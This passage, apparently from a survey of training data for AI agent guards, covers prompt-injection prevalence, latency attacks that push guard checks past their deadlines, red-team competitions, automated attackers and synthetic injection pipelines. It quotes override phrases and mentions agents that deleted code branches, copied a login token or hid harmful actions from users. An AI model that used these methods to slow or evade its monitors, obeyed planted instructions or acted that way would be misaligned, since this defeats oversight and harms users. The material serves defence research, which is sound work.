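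Even stopping can be dangerous for a robot with two legs. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, point out that a humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. It needs a fallback controller that brings it to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. The researchers define the *stoppability* of a robot's current state *x* as

V(x) = probability that the fallback reaches the stable stance in time, without a fall or forbidden collision on the way

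The robot counts as safe to stop when *V(x)* is above a chosen threshold. *V(x)* may be below the threshold when the robot is in the middle of a stride or reaching for something.

Sun and colleagues estimate this probability with a small neural network. To train it, they start a simulated robot from many recorded positions, run the fallback controller and record whether it succeeds. Most positions are easy to stop from, so after each round of training they collect more examples like the ones the network got wrong. They have also used the network on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, where it can trigger the fallback during a task, before the robot reaches a position from which it could no longer stop safely.

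Similarly, under a fail-closed policy, a humanoid should start a movement before its verdict arrives only if it can stop safely whenever the time limit expires. Otherwise it should wait for the verdict in a stable position.

### Slowing a check on purpose

Late verdicts have so far been accidents, but an attacker may be able to cause them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model do far more work than a similar ordinary input would require. For example, a language model might write a much longer answer, or a camera system might have to track many objects that do not exist. The answer can still be correct, so a monitor that checks only for wrong answers may miss the attack.

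Such an attacker can exploit either timeout policy. If the system fails open, a slow enough check lets the harmful action through. If it fails closed, the attacker can stop the agent from working, and a robot may halt somewhere unsafe.

How much the attacker has to slow the check depends on how close it already is to its limit. Suppose the check normally takes *T* seconds, the limit is *D* seconds, and the part that the attacker can slow down accounts for a share *f* of the normal time. Gu and colleagues show that the check misses its limit if the attacker makes that part more than

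1 + (D / T − 1) / f

times as slow. For a 0.6-second check with a one-second limit that spends 80% of its time writing, the threshold is about 1.8. An input that made the guard write a little less than twice as much as usual would be enough. A guard that writes only one token gives the attacker no such lever, although a long input could still slow its reading.

The most direct defence is a fixed *work budget*, a hard limit on how much a check may read and write. Gu and colleagues distinguish this from telling a model to be brief, which it may not obey. They also prefer it to detectors for inputs that slow checks down, since one attack on reasoning models evaded the detectors it was tested against at least 98% of the time. A budget treats every input the same way, so it does not have to recognise an attack.

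The limit has to apply before the slow work begins. TrackShield, one of the defences in the survey, protects a camera system that tracks moving objects. It limits how many objects the system may compare in each frame. Without the defence, an attack made the system miss a 50-millisecond deadline on every frame. The full defence, which also removes objects that are probably false, reduced this to 0.7% of frames but did not restore tracking accuracy. It barely helped a second system, because almost all of the delay arose in an earlier stage that the limit did not cover. A guard similarly needs a limit on its total time as well as on each part of its work.

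Attackers can also slow a check by overloading a shared server. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which small devices send difficult cases to a shared cloud model, much like the last stage of a cascade. When attackers flooded the system with requests from false identities, a cap on all untrusted traffic cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cap also raised the rejection rate for requests from legitimate users who had not proved their identity, from 2.8% to 52.1%.

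A system that gives its guard a budget still needs a timeout policy, because the guard may reach its limit before it produces a verdict. Guards that explain their reasoning before deciding are especially vulnerable, since an attacker who lengthens the explanation can push the decision past the limit. A developer could have the guard give its verdict first, but this would make it less accurate if the reasoning helps it decide. Otherwise, the system should treat an exhausted budget as a late verdict and hold any action that the agent cannot undo.

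## Why real attacks yield so little training data

Fast learned guards need examples of attacks, and the best examples would come from real use, because they show what attackers try and where agents fail. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls field data from agents that do security work a crucial source for training more robust agents. But most sessions contain no attack, and most attacks fail. When one succeeds, the developer may not notice it or may not be allowed to use the record.

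### How common attacks are

Prompt injections are easiest to count on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

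Few of these injections resemble the email that made an office agent resign on its user's behalf. Site owners wrote about 81% of them, often to stop AI systems from copying their content or to expose automated visitors. The most common template tells the AI to return random numbers. Adding injections from two other search services brought the collection to 15,387, but only 13 of those tried to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions, and 54 templates account for 95% of the collection.

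Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. One injection sent AI systems to a page that streams endless text. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not estimate how common injections are overall. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

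Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found, in the security company's own monitoring data, that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. They approached 1% of everything the company observed in May, while detections of short malicious inputs stayed about level. Long inputs often contain web pages, documents or tool outputs, so Check Point Research sees the rise as consistent with injection becoming an operational threat. That is plausible, but a detection is not a confirmed attack, and a detector that wrongly flagged even half a percent of harmless inputs could account for much of the May figure.

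| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Public web pages with a confirmed injection, October 2025 | About 1 in 124,000 |
| Google | Growth in malicious injections on public web pages, November 2025 to February 2026 | 32% |
| Check Point Research | Detections of long malicious inputs, May 2026 | Nearly 1% of what it observed |

None of these figures gives the share of agent sessions that contain an attack. An agent that opened 12 random web pages per session would encounter an injection about once in 10,000 sessions. It would encounter fewer on popular sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates. But many agents also read emails and private chats, which neither web scan covers. A website can also show an injection to AI agents while hiding it from ordinary crawlers.

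Incident reports cover some of what the scans miss. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 review by the security organisation OWASP listed plausible threats to agents, while its 2026 review documented vulnerabilities and breaches. In March 2026, for example, a version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, was released with a hidden backdoor and downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described individual web injections, including the first it had seen that was meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. These reports are good evidence that attacks happen, but a download count does not show what any agent did.

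### From sessions to examples

The number of sessions a developer needs in order to collect a given number of successful attacks is

sessions = examples wanted / (attack rate × success rate × detection rate)

Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains an attack, that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the developer detects 80% of the successes. All three inputs are assumptions. For 1,000 examples, the developer needs

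1,000 / (0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.8) = 1.25 billion sessions

The assumed success rate is at least close to a measured one. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 different injections from their collection, each in four page formats, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. A real agent has tools and a longer task, so its rate could be higher or lower.

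Failed attacks are still useful as examples of an agent's correct response, but they do not show where it goes wrong.

The shortage gets worse as the agent becomes more robust. If training cuts the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the developer needs 12.5 billion sessions to collect the same number of examples, 1,000. The remaining successes are also the most useful, because they reveal weaknesses that earlier training didn't fix.

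It also becomes harder to tell how robust the agent is. Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. In general, when *n* independent attacks all fail, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

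The developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Real attacks are seldom independent, because many reuse a template, and 300 copies of one template provide little more evidence than a single copy.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, cites Anthropic's published tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer with all its safeguards on. Attackers succeeded 8% of the time with a single attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. Data from one-off attacks would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

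### Successes that nobody notices

The assumed detection rate of 80% is probably too high. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were not visible to a person looking at the page, because they were in places such as hidden page code or text in the same colour as the background. An agent can also carry out both the attacker's task and the user's, so the employee receives a good out-of-office reply and has no reason to investigate.

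Models do not reliably report injections either. In the summary test, closed commercial models pointed out the injection in only 25.1% of runs. Across all the models, there were six runs in which the malicious instruction was identified and followed anyway.

Something similar happens when attackers use AI as a tool. Check Point Research studied intrusions in which AI did much of the work. In most of them, the AI's role was discovered through the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than through the victim's own detection.

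When attacks go undetected, the training data is biased as well as smaller. Both web scans started by searching for known phrases, so they mostly found injections that resemble known ones. Training a guard on the results would give it more examples of attacks that a phrase search can already find.

A developer could search more widely by running a classifier over the agent's logs, but someone would have to review what it flags. Suppose the classifier is as accurate as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of overreaching ones. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, which is an assumption. On average, 10,000 actions would then produce

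- 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 correct flags
- 9,999 × 0.004 = about 40 false flags

Only about one flag in 49 is real. To collect 1,000 real cases, the developer would have to run the classifier on about 12 million actions and review about 49,000 flags. At two minutes per flag (also an assumption), the review alone would take about 1,600 hours.

The web scans had the same problem in a milder form. In Common Crawl, 57% of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found were not injections, because tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. Google also found that most of its raw matches were harmless. It used Gemini to sort them, and people then reviewed the results.

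### Private records

Even when a developer finds a successful attack, the record may be too private to use. A trajectory of the resignation attack would include whatever the agent had read in the employee's inbox, including messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Check Point Research reports that the share of workplace AI prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data doubled from 2% to 4% in a year, and was 5.91% in business services. If each message in a session independently had a 4% chance of carrying such data, a session of 20 messages would have a 56% chance of containing at least one that did. The figure for office agents may well be higher, since people choose what to type into a prompt but an agent may read the whole inbox.

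Removing private details can also remove information a model needs for training. Whether a payment was an attack may depend on whether the account belonged to a regular supplier, and a model can't tell that from a blacked-out account number. Giving each account its own invented number and using it throughout the data would preserve the link between payments to the same account, but someone would still have to check that no private details remained.

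### Examples that fit only one set-up

An attack that works on one agent may fail on another, so a developer cannot simply borrow examples. In the summary test, the same 100 injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the models received a page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML code. The code often reveals that a passage is hidden, which may help a model recognise the passage as suspicious. (Part of the difference has a duller cause. The code is much longer than the text, and in 20.3% of runs the model failed to produce a usable answer at all.)

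Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the agent's tools and surroundings. According to manveerc, 8% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was operating a computer, but none succeeded in coding environments. In the OpenClaw tests described earlier, attacks through a group chat always succeeded because the software labelled the messages wrongly. Once a developer corrects the label, recordings of those attacks no longer show how the agent behaves. A new version of the model can also make old recordings obsolete. The planted text may still be useful, but someone has to rerun the attack to find out whether and where it succeeds.

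Rerunning a real attack requires the original environment, which may no longer exist. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about three months after the Common Crawl edition they had searched, 34% of the injections in visible or hidden page elements had disappeared, for example because a job advert had closed. A saved copy of the page preserves the text, but not a working website where an agent can click buttons and submit forms.

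Published research doesn't make up for the shortage of attack data. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. About 66% dealt mainly with inputs to the agent, such as injections and jailbreaks, while only four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with outputs, such as the misuse of tools. There is therefore much less research to support guards that judge actions than guards that screen text.

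### Anthropic's 52 real cases

Anthropic's test of auto mode included only 52 real cases of an agent overreaching. The company says the set is small because, for each case, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

These cases are mistakes by the agent, not attacks. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project, and another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Successful attacks are probably even rarer than such mistakes among a company's own employees, because an attacker has to plant something first, whereas an agent can be overeager on its own. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

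The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about three percentage points either side of 17% would take around 600 cases, more than 11 times as many as the company had.

Synthetic data gives a much narrower range. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 4% to 7%. But the test covers only data leaks, and generated attempts may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

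The 9% to 30% range doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. In the company's later study, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If employees are even somewhat like those testers, many dangerous actions were never collected. Those that were may have been more obvious, in which case the classifier's true miss rate could be above 17%.

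### Why robots have even fewer examples

Robots complete far fewer tasks than office agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a popular office agent runs 10 million sessions a day and that 10,000 robots each perform 50 tasks a day. At the rates assumed earlier, the office agent's developer would collect 1,000 successful attacks in 125 days. The robots' developer would need almost seven years, and by then would probably have replaced the robots and their models.

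Robots are also harder to attack than web agents, which further reduces the number of successful attacks. A hidden instruction on a website can reach any agent that opens the page, but a misleading sign has to be where the robot will see it. Liu and colleagues note that a physical attack has to keep working as the distance, viewing angle and lighting change and as objects block the view.

Researchers who stage attacks on real robots have to prevent injuries and damage. Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions make each recording more expensive and less like normal operation. Much of the research relies on simulation, which avoids the danger, but simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and emergency stops. A slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image, which changes the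 next movement, so small differences can grow during a task and a simulated trajectory may drift away from what a real robot would do.

Robot recordings also raise their own privacy problems, because they can capture people's homes, workplaces and voices. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called VLALeaks that could infer whether a given recording was in a robot model's training data. A developer who trains a model on a customer's recordings could therefore expose something about that customer even without publishing the recordings.

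There is also little published research on these attacks. As of 15 August 2026, Liu and colleagues had found 58 studies of attacks on embodied agents and closely related systems, 30 of them from 2026. Half of the 58 cover attacks on cameras and other sensors, and half cover attacks on the commands through which a model controls the robot, with some studies counted in both groups. Only four cover messages between robots, and only two cover a robot's memory and the other background material it consults. One of those two covers poisoning the worked examples in a robot's prompt, and the other covers spreading planted instructions across several kinds of input.

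These counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. Liu and colleagues suggest that memory deserves more attention, because a robot may retrieve a false memory repeatedly, long after the attacker has gone. A guard for such a robot would need examples that span several tasks, from when the attacker plants the memory to when the robot acts on it.

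## Producing attacks with people and automated attackers

Because real use yields so few successful attacks, developers pay people to attack their agents or build models that do it. Most attempts fail, someone has to verify the apparent successes, and many of those are near-copies of one another. A training example therefore costs

cost per usable example = (cost per attempt / success rate + cost of verifying) / share kept after removing duplicates

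Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs $0.50, 1% of attempts succeed, verifying a success costs $5, and half of the verified attacks are different enough to keep. Each success then costs $50 to find and $5 to verify, so each usable example costs $110. If training makes the agent more robust and only 0.1% of attempts succeed, a usable example costs $1,010, about nine times as much.

At low success rates, failed attempts make up nearly all of the cost. Duplicates raise the cost at any success rate. If only a tenth of the successes were distinct, the cost in the $110 example would rise to $550.

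### Public competitions

*Red teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs public red-teaming competitions with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of these, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Automated judges assessed each submission, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American governments' AI institutes.

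Participants could message an agent directly or plant text in data it would read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, nearly five times the 5.7% rate for direct messages.

In late 2025 Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition devoted to planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios. Each starts partway through a task and leaves a gap in an email, web page or file for the attacker to fill. The attacker can read the conversation so far and knows which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counts only if the agent takes that action and hides it from the user in its final reply. A program checks the action, and a language model judges the reply.

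| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per attempt | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Successes selected for a test set | 4,700 | 2,679 |

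Success rates in the arena varied widely around the average, depending on the model. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. At 15 cents an attempt, each success cost about $1.70 against Gemini and $29 against Claude. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks after three weeks.

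Prize money leaves out most of the cost, especially the participants' time. In both competitions the prizes came to about $86 per participant, for weeks of attempts. If each attempt in the arena took one minute and participants were paid $30 an hour, their work would have cost about $136,000, more than three times the prize pool. The organisers also had to write the scenarios, run an agent for every attempt and judge the results.

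Many of the successful attacks were also similar to one another, even after the organisers removed exact copies from the arena's counts. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For the test set, the organisers kept at most nine successes for each combination of model and scenario. Many of the selected attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model, so a developer who wants reliable examples has to test each one several times.

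Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the arena every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, but the rounds have come more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists one in the last quarter of 2025, one in the first quarter of 2026, and others in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack agents inside the software that companies use. The bounty could reveal faults in the surrounding software that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the mislabelled group messages in OpenClaw.

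### Who gets the attack data

Gray Swan restricts access to the attacks from both competitions. It uses the 4,700 attacks from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge for a private leaderboard. For the arena, it published the testing software but withheld most attack texts. Participating AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two government institutes received the full data. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.

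This policy limits misuse, but the published attacks are probably the least useful for training a strong model. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the selected attacks on other models, none of the ones collected on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, so the attacks most useful to developers are also the most dangerous to publish.

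Secrecy also keeps the test meaningful. If the attacks were public, a company could train its model on them and score well without making the model any more resistant to new attacks.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead released the code and all 19,157 training examples, including the attacks, for *SecPO*, a method of training models to resist prompt injection. Generating the attacks and training a small model on them took 288 processor-hours. Training a model more than three times as large on the finished examples took only 56, so other developers can use the examples without generating the attacks again.

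The team would rather restrict the ability to write attacks. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build attacks, but models from the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families agreed. As long as some capable models will help, refusals by others give defenders only a limited advantage.

The case for keeping attacks secret is strongest for those that beat robust models, because they are expensive to find and work against almost any model. It is weaker for attacks on poorly defended models. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' tests, successful searches against an undefended model cost an average of $0.88, so a criminal hardly needs a published collection. Secrecy hurts a small developer with no access to the private data more than it hurts the criminal.

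### How an automated attacker works

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that human red teaming finds valuable attacks but cannot supply enough of them, or enough variety, to train a model. An automated attacker can make many more attempts by repeating four steps:

1. Propose: a language model writes a text to plant, given a goal and a place to put it.
2. Run: software inserts the text and runs the target agent.
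3. Score: a program or a judge model checks what the agent did.
4. Update: the attacker uses the result to improve.

The update can change either the attack text or the model that writes it. In a *search*, the model stays the same and revises the text. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce attacks like those that scored well. This takes much more computation, but the model can use what it has learned on new targets.

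The attacker that OpenAI built for its Atlas browser agent, which found the resignation email, combines the two. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final version, and reinforcement learning rewards it for success. It has an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI does not show them the agent's full reasoning. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

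OpenAI's newer attacker, GPT-Red, trains against agents that are learning to resist it. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, while the defending agents earn one for resisting and completing their original task (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

An attacker trained for reward may cheat by changing something a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool response or a limited set of unprotected files. Programs and judge models check each attack, and any that breaks the rules earns no reward. Without these checks, the training data could fill with attacks that are impossible in practice.

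Automated attackers have also often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. In early experiments for GPT-Red, an attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Facing many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to tailor its attacks to them, which should increase the share of examples worth keeping.

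Against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Some of GPT-Red's lead probably comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

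Human attacks can also help train automated attackers. Gray Swan trained its attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its competitions. When Reflection hired the company to test its Beam model, Shade made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few of its injections worked, but it eventually found a successful one in most scenarios.

### Rare rewards and long runs

Training an attacker is hardest when the harm comes at the end of a long task. For the resignation attack to succeed, the agent has to open the planted email, accept its instructions, write the letter and send it. The attacker earns its reward only if the letter goes out. Engineers call this a *sparse reward*. If an attack has a chance *q* of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of surviving *n* steps is

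q^n

If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it survives 10 steps 35% of the time but 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. An attacker would need about 194 runs for each success at 50 steps. If every failure scores zero, the attacker cannot distinguish a draft that nearly worked from a hopeless one. The Atlas attacker faces this problem because some of the harmful tasks it causes take tens or even hundreds of steps.

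More detailed feedback helps the attacker. The Atlas simulator shows the attacker where the agent stopped following the planted instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues use a judge that scores progress from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of trials, an attacker that revised its text after each result succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

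The attacker has to test its drafts on the agent, because the text alone does not show what the agent will do several steps later. In their AgentDojo tests, Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the complete task in a fresh environment for every draft, often with several model and tool calls. At 3.75 seconds a step, the speed of the agent in the Safety Sentry test, a 50-step run would take about three minutes and 194 runs about ten hours. Running them in parallel would reduce the wait but not the amount of computing. GPT-Red's training saves some computing by resuming the agent from the point where the planted text appears.

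Scoring attacks can also be difficult. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers every goal an injection might have. A program can easily check whether an email went out, but not whether a medical report contains a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Simple tests of whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. One benchmark that Chen, Peng and colleagues used counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the response. This rule wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 sampled responses as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". The team instead asked three judge models three times each and accepted a success only if all nine verdicts agreed. This method made no errors on the same sample, but each verification took nine model calls.

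### What a search costs

Chen, Peng and colleagues generated training data without full agent runs. Their examples are short requests with some accompanying text, so each trial needs only one response from the model. The search tried eight candidates in each of 30 rounds, which makes 240 trials per example and about 4.6 million across all 19,157 examples.

The run took 18 hours on 16 NVIDIA H200 processors, including training an 8-billion-parameter model. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, this would cost $864. The search also made about nine million calls to Google's Gemini models, which wrote and judged the attacks. Assuming 0.05 cents per call, these would add about $4,500, bringing the total to roughly 28 cents per example. The team kept the highest-scoring attack for each example whether or not it had worked, so the cost per successful attack may be higher.

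The team considered other methods less practical. Some attacks use a model's internal calculations to adjust the planted text, which takes about one processor-minute per example. The whole set would take 319 processor-hours, only slightly more than the search used, although the search also relied on Google's computers. A better reason to avoid this method is that it produces unreadable text, which a simple filter can catch. The team also thought that training an attacker by reinforcement learning was almost infeasible outside the leading companies.

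Training the automated attacker GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. As a rough comparison, Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 processors, or some 7 million processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost $21 million. OpenAI's run may have been much larger or smaller, but a cost of this kind is worthwhile only if the attacker then produces a great many examples.

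Attacking complete agents costs more per trial than attacking single responses. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran searches of up to 800 trials on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. They tested two commercial models, as well as Qwen3.6-27B with no defence, with the older defence Meta-SecAlign, and with SecPO. Their average costs cover only successful searches, but a developer also has to pay for failed ones. The last column estimates the cost with failures included, assuming that each failed search used all 800 trials at the same price per trial.

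| Target | Cases broken | Average trials per success | Average cost of a successful search | Estimated cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 of 80 | 70 | $2.68 | $6 |
| Qwen, undefended | 65 of 80 | 26 | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen with Meta-SecAlign | 63 of 80 | 109 | $5.92 | $18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 80 | 164 | $8.64 | $340 |
| Qwen with SecPO | 7 of 80 | 227 | $34.90 | $1,300 |

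For Qwen, the published averages imply that a successful attack costs about 40 times as much with SecPO as with no defence. Including failed searches raises this to about 185 times. The cost formula predicts this increase, because many more searches fail against a more robust model.

Cheaper attacking models can offset part of the increase. The team's public version of the search uses less expensive models to write and judge the attacks, and can run all 64,000 trials for under $200, or about a third of a cent each. If it also broke seven of the SecPO cases, each success would cost less than $29. But a cheaper attacker may find fewer of the attacks that still work on a robust model, which are the ones its developer needs most.

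### Attacks on physical machines

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real system. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

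The vending machine was a convenient target because the attacks changed only prices and orders and couldn't hurt anyone. Testing the fire-exit attack on a real robot would require a mock exit and the safety precautions that Liu and colleagues recommend. Someone would also have to put the cart back after every trial, whereas software can reset a simulated inbox automatically.

Suppose each physical trial takes five minutes, including the reset, and needs two people who each earn $42 an hour. A trial then costs $7 in wages. A search of 240 trials, as in SecPO, would take 20 hours and cost $1,680 in wages to produce one example. A single robot would have to run day and night for almost 44 years to produce 19,157 examples.

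Developers can do what GPT-Red did, searching in simulation and using the real machine only to confirm the results. If a simulated attack costs *c*, each one needs *m* physical trials at a price of *p*, and a share *g* of the attacks also work on the robot, then

cost per confirmed attack = (c + m × p) / g

If a simulated attack costs $110, each of its ten physical trials costs $7, and a quarter of the attacks work on the robot, each confirmed attack costs $720. A more accurate simulator would lower that cost by raising *g*. Running fewer physical trials would also save money, but the testers need enough of them to try each attack under different conditions, because an attack that works from only one spot in the lobby may never work again.

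## Generating synthetic attacks and labels

Searching for attacks takes a lot of work because most attempts fail. Developers can produce examples with less work by taking a record of an agent doing its job properly and having a language model write an attack into it. The example is useful even if the attack would have failed, because the developer knows where the planted text is and what the agent should do next. However, the attacks, and often the labels, come from a single model, so a guard may learn that model's patterns instead of how to recognise attacks.

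### Building an example for the office agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, built a pipeline of this kind for training agents that call tools. For the office agent, with a filter added at the end, it would work like this:

1. Take a clean run, in which the agent searches the inbox, reads some messages and writes an out-of-office reply. The researchers took theirs from TOUCAN, a collection of 1.5 million records of tool use, and kept 402 user tasks on five platforms, one of which sends email.
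2. Invent an unwanted task that the agent's tools make possible. A language model receives the list of tools and returns a short instruction together with the exact tool call the attacker wants, such as an email of resignation to the chief executive.
3. Place the instruction in something the agent reads. A program adds one of 750 stock openings, such as an order to drop all other plans, and inserts the text at a random position in a tool's output.
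4. Obtain the correct continuation. The user's request has not changed, so the correct next action is still the one in the clean run, which is to write the reply.
5. Filter out examples that are malformed or implausible.

The method is named for an extra stage before training. At each step of the attacked run, the agent to be trained proposes three actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which knows where the planted text is, then writes a reflection on the user's goal, the attack, and why the correct action is better than the agent's proposals. The agent learns to write such a reflection before taking the correct action. In one example, the agent was downloading files, and the planted text contained an instruction to create a folder among the administrator's login keys. One of the agent's three proposals was to create the folder, and another was to ask the user for permission to do so.

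The pipeline produced 3,698 trajectories with 22,339 steps from 38 unwanted tasks. The email platform contributed 264 of these trajectories, built from 24 user tasks and nine unwanted ones. The researchers also planted 285 ordinary requests from other runs, so that the agent would learn to ignore planted text even when it doesn't sound malicious.

The reflections average 396 tokens. If each step has 3,000 tokens of context, and prices are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the reflections would cost about $330 in total, or 9 cents per trajectory. That is about a third of the estimated cost of each short SecPO example, even though each trajectory covers a whole task.

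Copying the answer from a clean run can leave the user unaware of the attack. In the file-downloading example, the correct final message reports the download without mentioning the attack. Random placement can also produce attacks that no outsider could carry out. The planted text in that example appears in a list of the user's own downloaded files, where an attacker could hardly write anything except perhaps a file name.

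A strict filter can remove most of what a generator produces. Zheng and colleagues filtered the data for StepGuard in two stages. First, a program checked, among other things, that every tool existed and that planted text appeared in a tool's output and not in the user's request. In a batch of 5,250 groups of related trajectories, 5,048 passed. A language model then scored each group on six points, including whether the tool outputs were plausible and whether the right step was marked as unsafe. 1,630 groups, or 31% of the batch, passed both stages.

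### Results of learning from mistakes

Wang, Li and colleagues tested their agents on AgentDojo with its standard attack, which presents the planted instruction as an important message. They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each agent, and measured each attacker's success on 100 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

| Agent | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | Success of the trained attacker |
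|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.59% | 27.84% | 98.5% |
| Llama with Meta-SecAlign | 0.95% | 23.71% | 69.5% |
| Llama with self-reflection | 1.26% | 37.11% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.97% | 60.82% | 59.5% |
| Qwen with self-reflection | 1.05% | 51.55% | 17.0% |

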